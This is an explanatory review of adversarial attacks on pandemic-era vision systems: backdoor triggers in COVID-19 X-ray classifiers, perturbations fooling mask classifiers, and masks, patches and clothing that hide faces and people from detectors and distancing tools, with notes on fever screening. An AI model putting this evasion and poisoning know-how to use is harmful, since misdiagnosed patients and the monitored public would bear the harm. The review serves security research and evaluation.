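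Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, planted backdoors in a later version of COVID-Net that was 94.3% accurate. They added a nearly white 5 by 5 square near the lower right corner of 698 (10%) of the 6,978 training images and continued training the model on the whole set. Only about 25 of the altered images showed COVID-19. They then tested the model on 150 other images, 50 from each class.

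To test whether the backdoor would persist, they trained the tampered model further on 6,980 clean images, as a hospital might when adapting a published model. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Attacker's target | Accuracy on clean images | Success with trigger | Clean accuracy after further training | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7 | 99.3 | 91.3 | 80.7 |
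| Pneumonia | 78.7 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 60.0 |
| COVID-19 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 73.3 |
| Any wrong label | 91.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 11.3 |

(The last two figures in the bottom row appear in the opposite order in the published table, but the text of the paper puts the success rate at about 10%.)

The trigger worked almost every time in the targeted attacks, but the tampering also made the model less accurate on clean images. Matsuo and Takemoto call this loss slight, yet in the attack towards "pneumonia" it was over 15 percentage points, too large to be explained by a small test set. Anyone who compared the model's accuracy with COVID-Net's published accuracy would have had reason to be suspicious.

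Further training on clean images removed most of this warning. In the pneumonia case, accuracy rose to 96.0%, above the original model's, while the trigger still worked on some images. But a third of the test images already belonged to the target class. If the model still assigned all of those to that class, the trigger moved 71% of the other images when the target was "normal", 60% when it was COVID-19 and 40% when it was "pneumonia".

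The attack towards "normal" is the most worrying for patients. The retrained model labelled 121 of the 150 images normal. Even if these included every healthy and every pneumonia image, at least 21 of the 50 infected patients were labelled normal. The non-targeted backdoor no longer worked after retraining, as its 11.3% success rate is no higher than the model's error rate on clean images.

### Shared images and shared weights

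Matsuo and Takemoto controlled the training as well as the data. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, assumed an attacker who can only insert images into the training set. They put small black squares on 40% of the training images in a public chest X-ray collection and trained a DenseNet to detect 14 diseases. With a 3 by 3 square, the model gave the target disease a score of at least 0.6 on 99.9% of images that had the square but came from patients without the disease. On clean images, its AUROC was 0.85, the same as that of a model without a backdoor.

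The 99.9% comes from the best point in training. A model trained on clean data reached 57% on the same measure, so 0.6 was a low threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the poisoned model reached 99.8% and the clean one 27%, which is much clearer evidence of a backdoor. Few outsiders, though, could tamper with 40% of a collection of over 100,000 X-rays.

Nwadike and colleagues also mixed triggered images into the test set. AUROC was still 0.847 when these images made up 1% of the set, and dropped clearly only when they made up 10%, to 0.761. An attacker who rarely uses the trigger could therefore go unnoticed even if the hospital keeps checking the model's accuracy. However, the model's heat maps shifted towards the trigger, which could alert a radiologist who looked at them.

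COVID-19 collections were easier to tamper with in one respect, because they were small and came from many sources. Matsuo and Takemoto's training data combined several public collections, but only 517 of its 13,958 images were of COVID-19. Someone who contributed 50 bad X-rays would have supplied about a tenth of that class. It is unclear whether so few would be enough for an attack to work, since Matsuo and Takemoto altered images in all three classes and did not test smaller shares.

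A model's weights can be published without sharing patients' records, so a tampered model can end up in many hospitals, and one trigger could work in all of them. The attacker would still have to get the trigger into a patient's X-ray. Matsuo and Takemoto edited the image file, but their square was only about 1% of the image's width, or roughly 4 millimetres on a chest X-ray. A small piece of lead on the detector would leave a similar white mark, though neither research group tried a physical trigger.

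## Attacks on face-mask detection

In face-mask detection tools, a face detector usually draws a box around each face in a camera frame, software crops and resizes the face, and a classifier labels it as masked, unmasked or, in some tools, wrongly masked. Sheikh and Zafar (2023), in *Untargeted white-box adversarial attack to break into deep learning based COVID-19 monitoring*, describe one tool that finds faces with a single-shot detector (a network that proposes and scores all its boxes in one pass) and classifies them with MobileNetV2. Other tools use one network to draw and label the boxes at the same time.

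An attacker can target the classifier, so that the tool mislabels a face, or the detector, so that the tool misses the face and gives no label. In the second case, the outcome depends on the tool's default behavior.

| Error | Camera that raises an alarm at bare faces | Door that opens only for masked faces |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the face | No alarm | Stays shut |
| The classifier labels a bare face "masked" | No alarm | Opens |
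| The classifier labels a masked face "unmasked" | False alarm | Stays shut |

Someone without a mask can get past an alarm camera by evading the detector, but needs to fool the classifier to open the door.

The usual accuracy test can also leave out faces that the detector misses. Suppose a detector normally finds 980 of 1,000 faces and the classifier labels 96% of those correctly. If an attack cuts the number of detected faces to 30, the classifier may still label about 96% of them correctly, so its accuracy looks unchanged even though the tool now misses 970 faces.

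Some tools are easy to fool without computing gradients. Sheikh and Zafar mention one that searches each face for a nose and a mouth. If it finds both, it reports no mask. If it finds only the nose, it reports a badly worn mask. If it finds neither, it reports a mask, so a person can pass by covering the lower half of their face with a hand.

### Edited images

Sheikh and Zafar attacked only the classifier. They collected 14,535 pictures of people: 4,789 with a mask, 4,746 without one, and 5,000 with the mask on the chin or below the nose. They adapted MobileNetV2 by transfer learning on 93% of the pictures. On 1,053 test pictures, split almost equally among the three classes, the model was 95.83% accurate (one passage of the paper gives 95.85%). They then ran FGSM on each test picture at nine values of ε. The conversion of ε to grey levels assumes that pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

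| ε | Grey levels (of 255) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 95.83 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 75.12 | 1.25 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 59.54 | 2.70 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 45.20 | 3.91 |
| 0.004 | 1.0 | 33.62 | 4.84 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 26.59 | 5.54 |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 22.51 | 6.07 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 18.52 | 6.46 |
| 0.008 | 2.0 | 16.33 | 6.76 |
| 0.009 | 2.3 | 14.53 | 6.98 |

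The model was often very confident in its wrong answers. An average loss of 6.98 corresponds to a score of about 0.001 for the correct class. As with the chest images, the smallest change in the table would disappear if the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file.

Sheikh and Zafar edited image files and left live video for future work. They added the perturbation after resizing each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who could only alter the camera's original frame would need a perturbation that still worked after the tool cropped and resized the face.

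Sheikh and Zafar report that at the final accuracy of 14.53%, most of the test pictures were wrongly labelled "incorrect mask". An entry system that rejects both bare faces and badly worn masks would still reject a bare face with that label, so the 85% error rate is not the share of maskless people who would get in. The attack would mainly stop people who were wearing their masks properly. In the paper's example, the model labelled a masked face correctly with 99.95% confidence, then labelled the altered version "incorrect mask" with 100% confidence. Rahman's group produced the same kind of error in 2020, when they caused a masked face to be labelled "maskless".

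However, some people might have got through. At the largest ε, the model labelled only 153 of the 1,053 pictures correctly. Of these 1,053 pictures, 353 showed badly worn masks, so at least 200 badly worn masks received another label, and the model cannot have labelled everything "incorrect mask". The door would open for anyone labelled "with mask". Sheikh and Zafar ran only non-targeted attacks. A targeted attack towards "with mask" on the other two classes would measure this risk directly.

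The results also help show whether medical images are unusually fragile. At an ε of 0.003, the mask classifier lost 53% of its clean accuracy. In the 2021 experiment by Pal, Gupta and colleagues, VGG16 lost 57% of its accuracy on CT scans at the same ε, but only about a quarter on X-rays. The CT model was trained on about 600 images, and the mask model on about 13,500 ordinary photographs. So a model can fail this easily without medical images or a tiny training set, although the two experiments used different networks.

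In *Security Vulnerability in Face Mask Monitoring System* (Ul Haque, Zafar and Roshan, 2023), the same two researchers and a colleague tested a black-box attack, in which the attacker had only partial information about the model and no access to its weights. Accuracy on the images still fell from 96.48% to 49.25%, a loss of 47 percentage points, compared with up to 81 in the white-box experiment. An accuracy of 49.25% is no better than guessing if there are two equally common classes, but clearly better if there are three.

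Panigrahi, Sethy and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Real-Time Video Surveillance*, studied video rather than single pictures. They trained ShuffleNet V1, a small network designed for devices with little computing power, to check masks in real time. They then used FGSM with the model's weights to alter video frames, and report that the altered frames deceived the system. The attack changed the digital frames, not the scene in front of the camera.

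FGSM suits live video because it needs only one gradient per frame. But Panigrahi and colleagues set ε at 0.13, over 14 times the largest value in Sheikh and Zafar's table. If both groups used a 0-to-1 scale, each pixel could change by about 33 grey levels, and a guard watching the altered feed would probably notice the noise.

### Masks printed with a face

Shops have sold masks printed with the lower half of a face. In *Masked Faces with Faced Masks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a mask could fool a face recogniser and a mask detector at the same time. Face recognition is less reliable when people wear masks, so an operator may add a mask detector to flag doubtful identifications. Someone who wants to stay anonymous would want to avoid that flag too.

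Most of the experiment used edited photographs. Zhu and colleagues took 3,530 pictures of 80 celebrities and covered the lower half of each face with the lower half of a computer-generated face. To make the new half fit, they used Delaunay triangulation, which divides a face into triangles between landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. They stretched each triangle of the generated face over the matching triangle of the real one.

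They made two stronger versions using the weights of both target models. One adds PGD noise to the mask area, and the other combines weaker noise with a filter that blends neighbouring pixels. For comparison, they attacked plain medical masks with several older methods, including FGSM and BIM. The table shows how often the detector reported a mask and how often the recogniser's best match was the right person, both in per cent.

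| Mask in the photograph | Mask detected | Right person identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.53 | 73.89 |
| Plain, with FGSM | 62.10 | 48.95 |
| Plain, with BIM | 39.41 | 0.39 |
| Printed face | 27.74 | 51.46 |
| Printed face, with noise | 7.30 | 0.001 |
| Printed face, with noise and filter | 6.95 | 0.001 |

Printing a face on the mask, without any adversarial perturbation, lowered the mask detector's detection rate from 90.53% to 27.74%, a drop of 63 points. The best attack lowered it by only another 21 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that developers train mask detectors on plain masks, so a mask showing a mouth and chin is unlike the training data. The face recogniser still identified about half of the people wearing printed-face masks, and the added noise caused nearly all of the remaining drop in its performance.

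A mask from a shop might work less well because the buyer could choose only from the designs in stock. For each celebrity, Zhu's group chose the most similar of 3,136 generated faces, which should make the border between mask and skin harder to find.

Everyone in the altered photographs is wearing a mask, and the attack makes the detector label them unmasked. This helps someone who wants to hide their identity without drawing attention to the mask, but they would be turned away at a door that admits only masked visitors. These detection rates therefore don't show that someone with a bare face could get around a mask rule by passing as masked.

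Pandemic restrictions prevented Zhu and colleagues from recruiting people to wear the masks, so they printed 20 altered faces on paper, photographed the prints, digitally cut out the mask areas and laid them over the original photographs. This tests whether a pattern survives printing and photographing, but not how it is affected by folds in the fabric, changing light or head movement.

After printing, the detector found all 20 plain masks and 19 of the 20 plain masks with BIM noise. The noise had cut the detection rate to 39% in the digital test, but it lost nearly all of that effect in print. The detector found only two of the 20 masks in each of the three printed-face versions, with or without added noise, so the picture of a face clearly still worked after printing. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 20 runs from about 1% to 32%, so the test could easily have missed a real difference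 between these versions. The added noise still affected the recogniser, whose success rate was 56% with the printed face alone and zero with either version that had added noise.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the masks on two face-recognition models whose weights they had not used to design the attack. In the digital test, these models were correct 5% to 7% of the time against the strongest version. The team tested only one mask detector and had used its weights in the attack, so the transfer results apply only to face recognition.

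### Identifying the person behind the mask

The best-known physical experiment with a printed mask tested face recognition, not mask detection. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) tried to stop a surveillance system from identifying people. They used photographs of 100 people and the weights of a face recogniser to compute one pattern for all wearers, and printed it on fabric and on paper.

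Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked down a corridor seven times in view of a surveillance camera. They walked once without a mask, once in each of the two adversarial masks and once in each of four comparison masks: a standard blue one, one with random colours, and two printed with the lower half of a man's or a woman's face. The system found each face, compared it with stored images of the participants, and counted a person as identified if it recognised them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames.

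| Mask | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83 |
| Random colours | 54.76 |
| Blue | 53.04 |
| Man's face | 30.85 |
| Woman's face | 28.36 |
| Adversarial, fabric | 5.72 |
| Adversarial, paper | 4.61 |

The system identified only one of the 30 participants in the adversarial fabric mask (reported as 3.34%). With each comparison mask, it identified at least 25 (83.34%). This difference is far too large to be chance. Because the participants wore real masks while walking, the result is much stronger physical evidence than photographs of printed faces. The masks had a similar effect on recognisers that the researchers had not used to make the pattern.

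The 3.34% measures face identification, not mask detection, as the corridor test included no mask classifier. A system that fails to match a face to a name can still correctly determine what covers the mouth and nose. Zolfi and colleagues sometimes write that wearers evaded "detection", meaning that the system did not identify them.

The percentages in the table cover only frames in which the face detector found a face, so they don't measure missed faces either. If the detector had missed a participant in half of the frames, the calculation would have excluded those frames.

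It is uncertain how a mask classifier would have classified the fabric mask. The computed pattern resembles the lower half of a man's face, even when Zolfi's group used only photographs of women to make it. The detector in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues did badly on printed faces, so a mask classifier might well have labelled the wearer unmasked. That would be another false alarm, since every wearer was following the mask rule.

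The corridor test also shows that per-frame recognition rates can be misleading for video. With the two printed-face comparison masks, the system recognised the wearer in only about 30% of frames but still identified at least 25 of the 30 people.

### Hiding from the face detector

The corridor system found faces with MTCNN, a widely used detector that researchers had already attacked before the pandemic. MTCNN runs three networks in sequence. The first proposes regions that may contain a face, and the other two refine those proposals. In *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019) attacked only the first network, because the other two cannot find a face in a region that the first has not proposed.

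Black-and-white patterns made the face detector MTCNN much more likely to miss a face, whether they were attached to a medical mask or directly to the cheeks. The patterns were computed using the detector's weights and printed on an ordinary printer. To help them work in real conditions, they were optimised over photographs with different head positions and lighting, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attack was tested on videos recorded at close, medium and long range, with results averaged over 1,000 frames.

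The patterns did not transfer well to people whose photographs Kaziakhmedov and colleagues had not used. An attacker could make a set for personal use but could not expect it to work for other people. The attack also required the detector's weights, which are public for MTCNN but usually not for commercial cameras.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, designed printed cheek patches without using the target's weights. They developed the patches on three public detectors, including MTCNN, and tested them on detectors they treated as black boxes. They used Grad-CAM, the technique behind the heat maps on chest X-rays, to find the regions that most influenced the public detectors' output, then searched for a pattern that would spread the detectors' attention away from the face. Using several detectors reduces the risk that the pattern exploits a weakness found in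 only one.

Seventeen people took part in the experiments. The software on a laptop, four smartphones and a surveillance camera found faces when testers wore no patches or random ones, but not when they wore adversarial ones. A separate comparison on two research detectors, Light-DSFD and Yoloface, used 200 pictures at each of three distances. The attack's success rate, the share of pictures in which the detector missed the face, reached 97.5% at 60 cm. The new patches did better than the method of Kaziakhmedov and colleagues at every distance.

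The researchers also counted frames in four videos, all with the same detector.

| Video | Frames | Frames with a detected face |
|---|---|---|
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 | 647 (100%) |
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |

The patches hid the face in most frames but became less effective at greater distances, where the camera records less of their detail. Even in the 90 cm video, a mask tool could classify the face in 19 frames, so an alarm that needs only one unmasked frame could still go off. A camera above an entrance may also be several metres away, well beyond the range of these tests.

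Evidence on newer detectors is less direct. Ma and colleagues tried the patches on six more detectors, including RetinaFace and a version of YOLO, and compared each detector's confidence with and without the patches. Confidence generally fell, but YOLO8Face and DBFace showed some resistance in good light. A detector misses a face only if its confidence falls below the threshold that the operator has set. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, would hide a face if the threshold were 0.7 but not if it were 0.5.

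The surveillance camera in these tests also had an infrared temperature sensor, which stopped working whenever the software found no face, so a missed face could disable temperature screening as well as the mask check. The patches also disrupted face unlocking on three of the phones. They failed on the iPhone, which projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face and so doesn't depend on a flat image.

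Ma's group acknowledge that people may notice the patches, which measured 5 by 6 cm in the main tests. Smaller patches were much less effective. To disguise the pattern, the researchers built it into a decorated medical mask, and its success rate against Yoloface fell only slightly. The decorated mask is useful for avoiding face detection, but not for someone who wants to go without a mask. That person would need to wear the two large printed paper patches on their cheeks, and a guard at a staffed entrance would see both the patches and the uncovered mouth.

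## Attacks on social-distancing detection

A mask tool judges each face separately, but a distancing tool has to locate two people correctly before it can flag anything. Yang, Yurtsever and colleagues (2020), in *A Vision-based Social Distancing and Critical Density Detection System for COVID-19*, describe a typical design for one fixed camera:

1. A detector (they tried Faster R-CNN and YOLOv4) draws a box around each person in the frame.
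2. The software takes the midpoint of the box's bottom edge as the place where the person is standing.
3. It converts this point from pixels to a position on the ground. To do so, it multiplies the point, written as (x, y, 1), by a 3 by 3 matrix and divides the first two results by the third. Someone has to work out the matrix once for each camera, for instance from a floor plan.
4. It computes the distance between every two people and counts a violation if the distance is under 2 metres.

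Suppose A stands at a corner, B stands 0.9 metres east of A, and C stands 1.2 metres north of A.

| Pair | Distance | Detector finds all three | Detector misses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 m | Violation | Violation |
| A and C | 1.2 m | Violation | Not measured |
| B and C | 1.5 m | Violation | Not measured |

Missing one person removes two of the three violations, but this system gives a general warning whenever any pair is too close, so the warning would still go off. If B stood in a queue halfway between two people 3 metres apart, hiding B would remove both violations and stop the warning. A tight group of ten people has 45 violations, and hiding one person removes only nine.

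The same system also advises people not to enter when the area is too crowded. For a street in Oxford, the calculated limit was 0.0104 people per square metre, which is between 10 and 11 people in an area of 1,000 square metres. One undetected person could therefore prevent the warning if 11 people were present, but not if there were more.

### When the box moves

An attack can also change the measured distance between people without hiding anyone. *DeepSOCIAL* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2020) uses the same foot-of-the-box method on the Oxford footage. In its overhead map, 10 pixels equal 98 cm and the threshold is 20 pixels, so two people 18 pixels apart (1.76 m) count as a violation. If an attack moves the foot of one box 3 map pixels away from the other person, the measured distance becomes 2.06 m and the pair no longer counts as a violation.

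One pixel in the camera image can cover much more ground than one pixel on the map. For a level camera, the distance to a person's feet is the camera's height times its focal length in pixels, divided by how many pixels the feet are below the horizon. With a height of 4 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, feet 400 pixels below the horizon are 10 m away, and raising the bottom of the person's bounding box by 10 pixels adds only 26 cm to the estimate. At 100 pixels below the horizon, the person is 40 m away and the same shift adds 4.4 m. A detector that cuts off a distant person's legs could therefore place that person outside their group.

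Large measurement errors don't always matter. *Automatic Social Distance Estimation From Images* (2021) gives the example of a true distance of 1.9 m that a tool estimates as 0.1 m. The error is 94.7%, but the tool still correctly reports a violation. If the tool estimated 2.1 m, the error would be only 10.5%, but it would miss the violation.

Some tools also depend on the size of the box. The method in *Analyzing Worldwide Social Distancing through Large-Scale Computer Vision* (2020) compares the distance between the centres of two boxes with their average height, and flags people who are within about one person's height of each other. It would flag two people whose boxes are 200 pixels high with centres 190 pixels apart. If an attack shrank one box to a height of 160 pixels around the same centre, the average height would fall to 180 pixels and the pair would no longer be flagged.

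### Why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is all an attacker has to change, whereas a detector produces hundreds of candidate boxes. YOLOv2, for example, divides a 416 by 416 image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. Each box has a position, a size, an objectness score (for whether it contains any object) and a score for each class.

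The detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person. It discards those with low scores, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. Suppose two boxes cover one person, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the detector discards anything below 0.5. If an attack lowers the first score to 0.3, the detector discards that box and keeps the second, which it would otherwise have deleted as a duplicate. To hide the person, the attacker has to lower the score of every box covering them to below 0.5.

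The opposite attack creates extra bounding boxes, so that a false box beside a real person adds a distancing violation. If two boxes remain on one person, the system counts them as two people standing almost in the same place.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, target three parts of the detector with a loss that penalises high scores for "person", boxes that match the person's true position, and overlap between high-scoring boxes. They expect the third penalty to make boxes delete one another, but non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box in an overlapping group, and boxes that no longer overlap would all survive. Removing this penalty did weaken their attack on YOLOv5, perhaps because the penalty also lowers the boxes' scores. A distancing tool would count any boxes that the penalty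 merely spread apart as extra people.

### Patches and clothes that hide people

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes faint changes to an image file from patterns that a person can carry or wear. Tests of such patterns on general-purpose person detectors are the closest available evidence on attacks on distancing tools.

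The best-known early example predates the pandemic. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch of about 40 by 40 cm to hold in front of the body. They pasted it onto photographs of pedestrians, randomly varying its size, angle and brightness, and used YOLOv2's gradients to adjust the patch so that it lowered the highest objectness score in the image. Two further loss terms kept the colours printable and the pattern smooth.

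With the finished patch, YOLOv2 found 26.46% of the people it had found before. A patch of random noise left 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop. A patch made to lower the "person" score instead of the objectness score left 77.58%. These figures all come from digital tests. The group also filmed a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well when held in the right place, but they did not measure how often it worked. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors in the 2020 distancing system.

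Later attacks cover whole outfits so that the pattern stays visible when the wearer turns round. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) explains that attackers can design a patch that repeats without visible joins, print it across a length of cloth and have the cloth made into clothes. They also simulate folds in the fabric while designing the patch.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) made clothes that look like ordinary camouflage. They assembled the pattern from small tiles and optimised both the tiles and their arrangement on a 3D model of a person, placed in street scenes with sun, rain, dusk and night lighting. In 1,216 digital test images, YOLOv5 missed 97.5% of the people in these clothes, compared with 12.8% of those in random camouflage and 12.6% of those with the 2019 patch. The next table gives the percentage of people missed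 at different simulated distances.

| Distance | AdvTiles clothes | Random camouflage | 2019 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9 | 16.8 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4 | 24.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 m | 93.0 | 30.1 | 13.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8 | 30.1 | 21.7 |
| 9 m | 60.8 | 32.2 | 28.1 |

The detector misses people more often when they are further away, even in random camouflage. The optimised pattern therefore raises the miss rate by 79 percentage points at 3 m but only 29 at 9 m, and many street cameras film people from much further away. The overall rate of 97.5% is also higher than the rate at any distance in the table, so the main test must have used easier conditions.

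Viewing angle mattered less. The rate stayed above 95% from the front, sides and back. It fell from 98.8% with the camera 5 degrees above the horizontal to 88.9% at 30 degrees, the steepest angle tested. A distancing camera on a tall building may look down more steeply than that.

The clothes also worked on some detectors the attacker had not used. A pattern made for YOLOv8 hid people from YOLOv5 in 75.8% of cases, from the 2026 detector YOLO26 in 63.2%, and from FCOS in 97.2%.

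Wang and colleagues then had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The success rate was above 90% from most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is much better evidence than the 2019 demonstration. However, the main paper breaks down the physical results only by angle, so the evidence for the decline with distance comes from the simulation.

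Yan's group returned to a small patch, 24 by 24 cm, and measured its success in digital tests by average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. They counted the detector's own boxes on unaltered photographs as correct, so average precision was 100% without the patch. The patch lowered it to 7.42% on YOLOv8, 6.95% on YOLOv9 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN.

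Yan and colleagues' physical test covered distances of only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. They call 1.5 m far-range for surveillance, but it is less than the gap a distancing tool is supposed to check between two people. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

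The 2019 method appeared much more effective in Yan's tests than in Wang's. Against YOLOv5, it cut average precision to 13.39% in Yan's comparison but hid only 12.6% of people in Wang's. The papers used different measures, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Yan's group used photographs of pedestrians, while Wang's group put the patch on a 3D figure viewed from all sides. When Wang's group repeated the 2019 pattern over the whole outfit, its success rate rose to 62.1%, which suggests that a single patch was often too small or out of view.

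*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that makes a detector miss every object in an image, wherever in the image the patch appears. If this worked as a poster in front of a distancing camera, it would hide a whole crowd without their knowledge, and nobody would need to wear special clothing.

### From missed people to missed violations

Rahman's group included distancing in their 2020 test of six applications. No other published experiment seems to have attacked a distancing tool and measured the effect on the violations or distances it reports. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Covid-19 Monitoring Solutions*, a Mitacs announcement of a research project on distancing and masks, contains no measurements. In *Edge Computing for Smart-City Human Habitat*, Choudhury, Sarma and colleagues (2024) built a monitoring system with YOLOv4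 that also detects cyber-attacks. The attacks they list include phishing, stolen passwords and database tampering, but none involves an altered image.

Success rates for attacks on person detectors can't fill this gap directly, partly because they usually count frames. *VFACamou* (2026), another study of adversarial clothing, defines physical success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the wearer. Suppose two people stand too close together for five seconds in front of a 24-frame-per-second camera, and one wears clothing that hides them in 60.8% of frames. If the detector always finds the other person, it finds both in about 47 of the 120 frames. A tool that adds up violations frame by frame would miss 61% of them, but a tool that counts each pair once would still record the violation.

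If both people wore the clothes and the detector's misses were independent, it would find both in about 18 frames, which is still enough for a tool that needs only one frame.

Tracking can fill in some missed detections. Rezaei and Azarmi use a Kalman filter, which predicts a person's next position from their earlier movement, so the system can keep locating someone who briefly disappears behind another pedestrian. If a tracker kept a missing person for 24 frames, the attack would have to work on more than 24 frames in a row. Tracking doesn't help if the detector never finds the person. Many trackers wait for several detections in a row before they accept a new person, and an attack could prevent that even if it failed in a few frames.

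The detector may still draw a box near a person counted as missed. In the *AdvTiles* tests, YOLOv5 found 2.5% of people, and its precision (the share of its boxes that were correct) was 24.8%. That implies roughly 76 wrong boxes per 1,000 people, compared with about 20 for random camouflage. Some of these boxes could have overlapped the wearer too little to count as correct. A distancing tool would still place someone near that spot, possibly at the wrong distance.

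Crowd statistics are harder to change than a warning about one pair. In *B-SDA*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2021) filmed pedestrians at traffic intersections from high above and found a violation rate of 15.6% during the pandemic, compared with 31.4% before it. If each violator were close to just one other person and 1% of pedestrians, chosen at random, were invisible to the detector, the measured rate would fall from 15.6% to about 15.4%. Under the same assumption about violators, hiding people would produce the whole drop from 31.4% to 15.6% only if about half of all pedestrians wore clothes that hid them from the detector.

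The system's ordinary errors were probably a bigger problem than a few people in adversarial clothes. Its detector had an average precision of 63.0%, and its tracker scored 47.6% on a measure that starts at 100% and subtracts for missed people, false detections and mixed-up identities. The camera was also so high up that each pedestrian was very small in the image, which would leave few pixels for a printed pattern.

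Some distancing tools don't draw a box around each person. González-Trejo and Mercado-Ravell (2021), in *Monitoring Social-distance in Wide Areas during Pandemics*, trained networks to mark areas where people stand too close together, using maps of crowd density. This lets the tool handle people who are far away or partly hidden. An attacker would have to change the output for a whole area, and a pattern that suppresses boxes in YOLO might have no effect on this tool.

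## What has been tested in thermal fever screening

A distancing tool fails when its detector misses a person, but a fever screener can fail even when it finds every face correctly, because it must also measure each person's temperature to within about half a degree.

### From infrared radiation to an alarm

Skin gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The camera also picks up some radiation that the skin reflects and some that comes from the air. Mazdeyasna and Wang, in *Impact of External Factors on the Accuracy of Infrared Thermographs*, a set of laboratory tests at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write the total as

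E = ε·τ·σ·T⁴ + (1 − ε)·τ·σ·T_r⁴ + (1 − τ)·σ·T_a⁴

T is the temperature of the skin, T_r that of the surroundings it reflects and T_a that of the air, all in kelvins. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and τ is the share of the radiation that gets through the air. The emissivity ε is the ratio of the skin's radiation to the most any surface could emit at that temperature. For skin it is about 0.98, so nearly all the radiation comes from the skin, and the software can solve the equation for T. But at 35 °C, one extra degree raises the skin's radiation by only about 1.3%.

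Thermal camera readings also drift. For the FDA-led clinical study *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography*, Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues (2020) placed a blackbody, a plate with a precisely known temperature (35 °C), beside each person's face. The software subtracts the camera's reading of the plate from the true value and adds the difference to every pixel. If the camera reads the plate as 34.6 °C, the software adds 0.4 °C to the whole image. In the laboratory tests, changes in humidity, room temperature and distance shifted readings by up to 0.97 °C without a blackbody and up to 0.11 °C with one.

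The software then has to choose where on the face to read the temperature. Zhou and colleagues compared 17 options. The inner corner of the eye is a good place because a large artery supplies it with blood and it loses little heat. The highest temperature anywhere on the face worked about as well, and in 59.5% of images it was at the inner corner of an eye. This whole-face maximum had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 for detecting fever, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 for the highest forehead temperature.

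Finally, the software compares the reading with a threshold. The highest facial temperature was on average 1.2 to 1.3 °C below the oral temperature, so the threshold has to be lower than the usual definition of a fever. For one of the two cameras, the best facial threshold for detecting an oral temperature of 37.5 °C or more was 36.19 °C. Someone with an oral temperature of 38 °C would typically have a facial reading of about 36.75 °C, so an attacker would have to lower it by roughly 0.6 °C to hide the fever. Without a blackbody, a change in room conditions could also lower the reading by that much.

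### Errors without an attacker

The FDA-led team later analysed the full set of more than 1,000 people, including those in the first study. *Infrared Thermography for Measuring Elevated Body Temperature* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also compared the cameras with six models of handheld forehead thermometer. The table gives percentages for an oral temperature threshold of 37.5 °C for fever.

| Device | People with fever detected | People without fever cleared |
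|---|---|---|
| Camera 1, first study (Zhou and colleagues) | 85 | 94 |
| Camera 2, first study (Zhou and colleagues) | 94 | 89 |
| Camera 1, full study (Wang and colleagues) | 88 | 88 |
| Best forehead thermometer (Wang and colleagues) | 70 | 85 |
| Worst forehead thermometer (Wang and colleagues) | 3 | 100 |

All the camera figures use the highest temperature on the face. Those from the first study are slightly inflated, because Zhou's group chose each threshold after seeing the results for the people it was tested on. In the full study, the group calibrated the cameras on 60% of the people and tested them on the rest. With the best calibration, both detection and clearance rates were between 84% and 94%. But only about 45 people in camera 1's test group had a fever, so the 95% confidence interval for that camera's 88% detection rate runs from about 76% to 95%.

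Even a good screener produces mostly false alarms when fever is rare. If 10 of 10,000 travellers are feverish, a camera that correctly classifies 88% of those with a fever and 88% of those without would detect about nine of the 10 and wrongly stop about 1,200 others.

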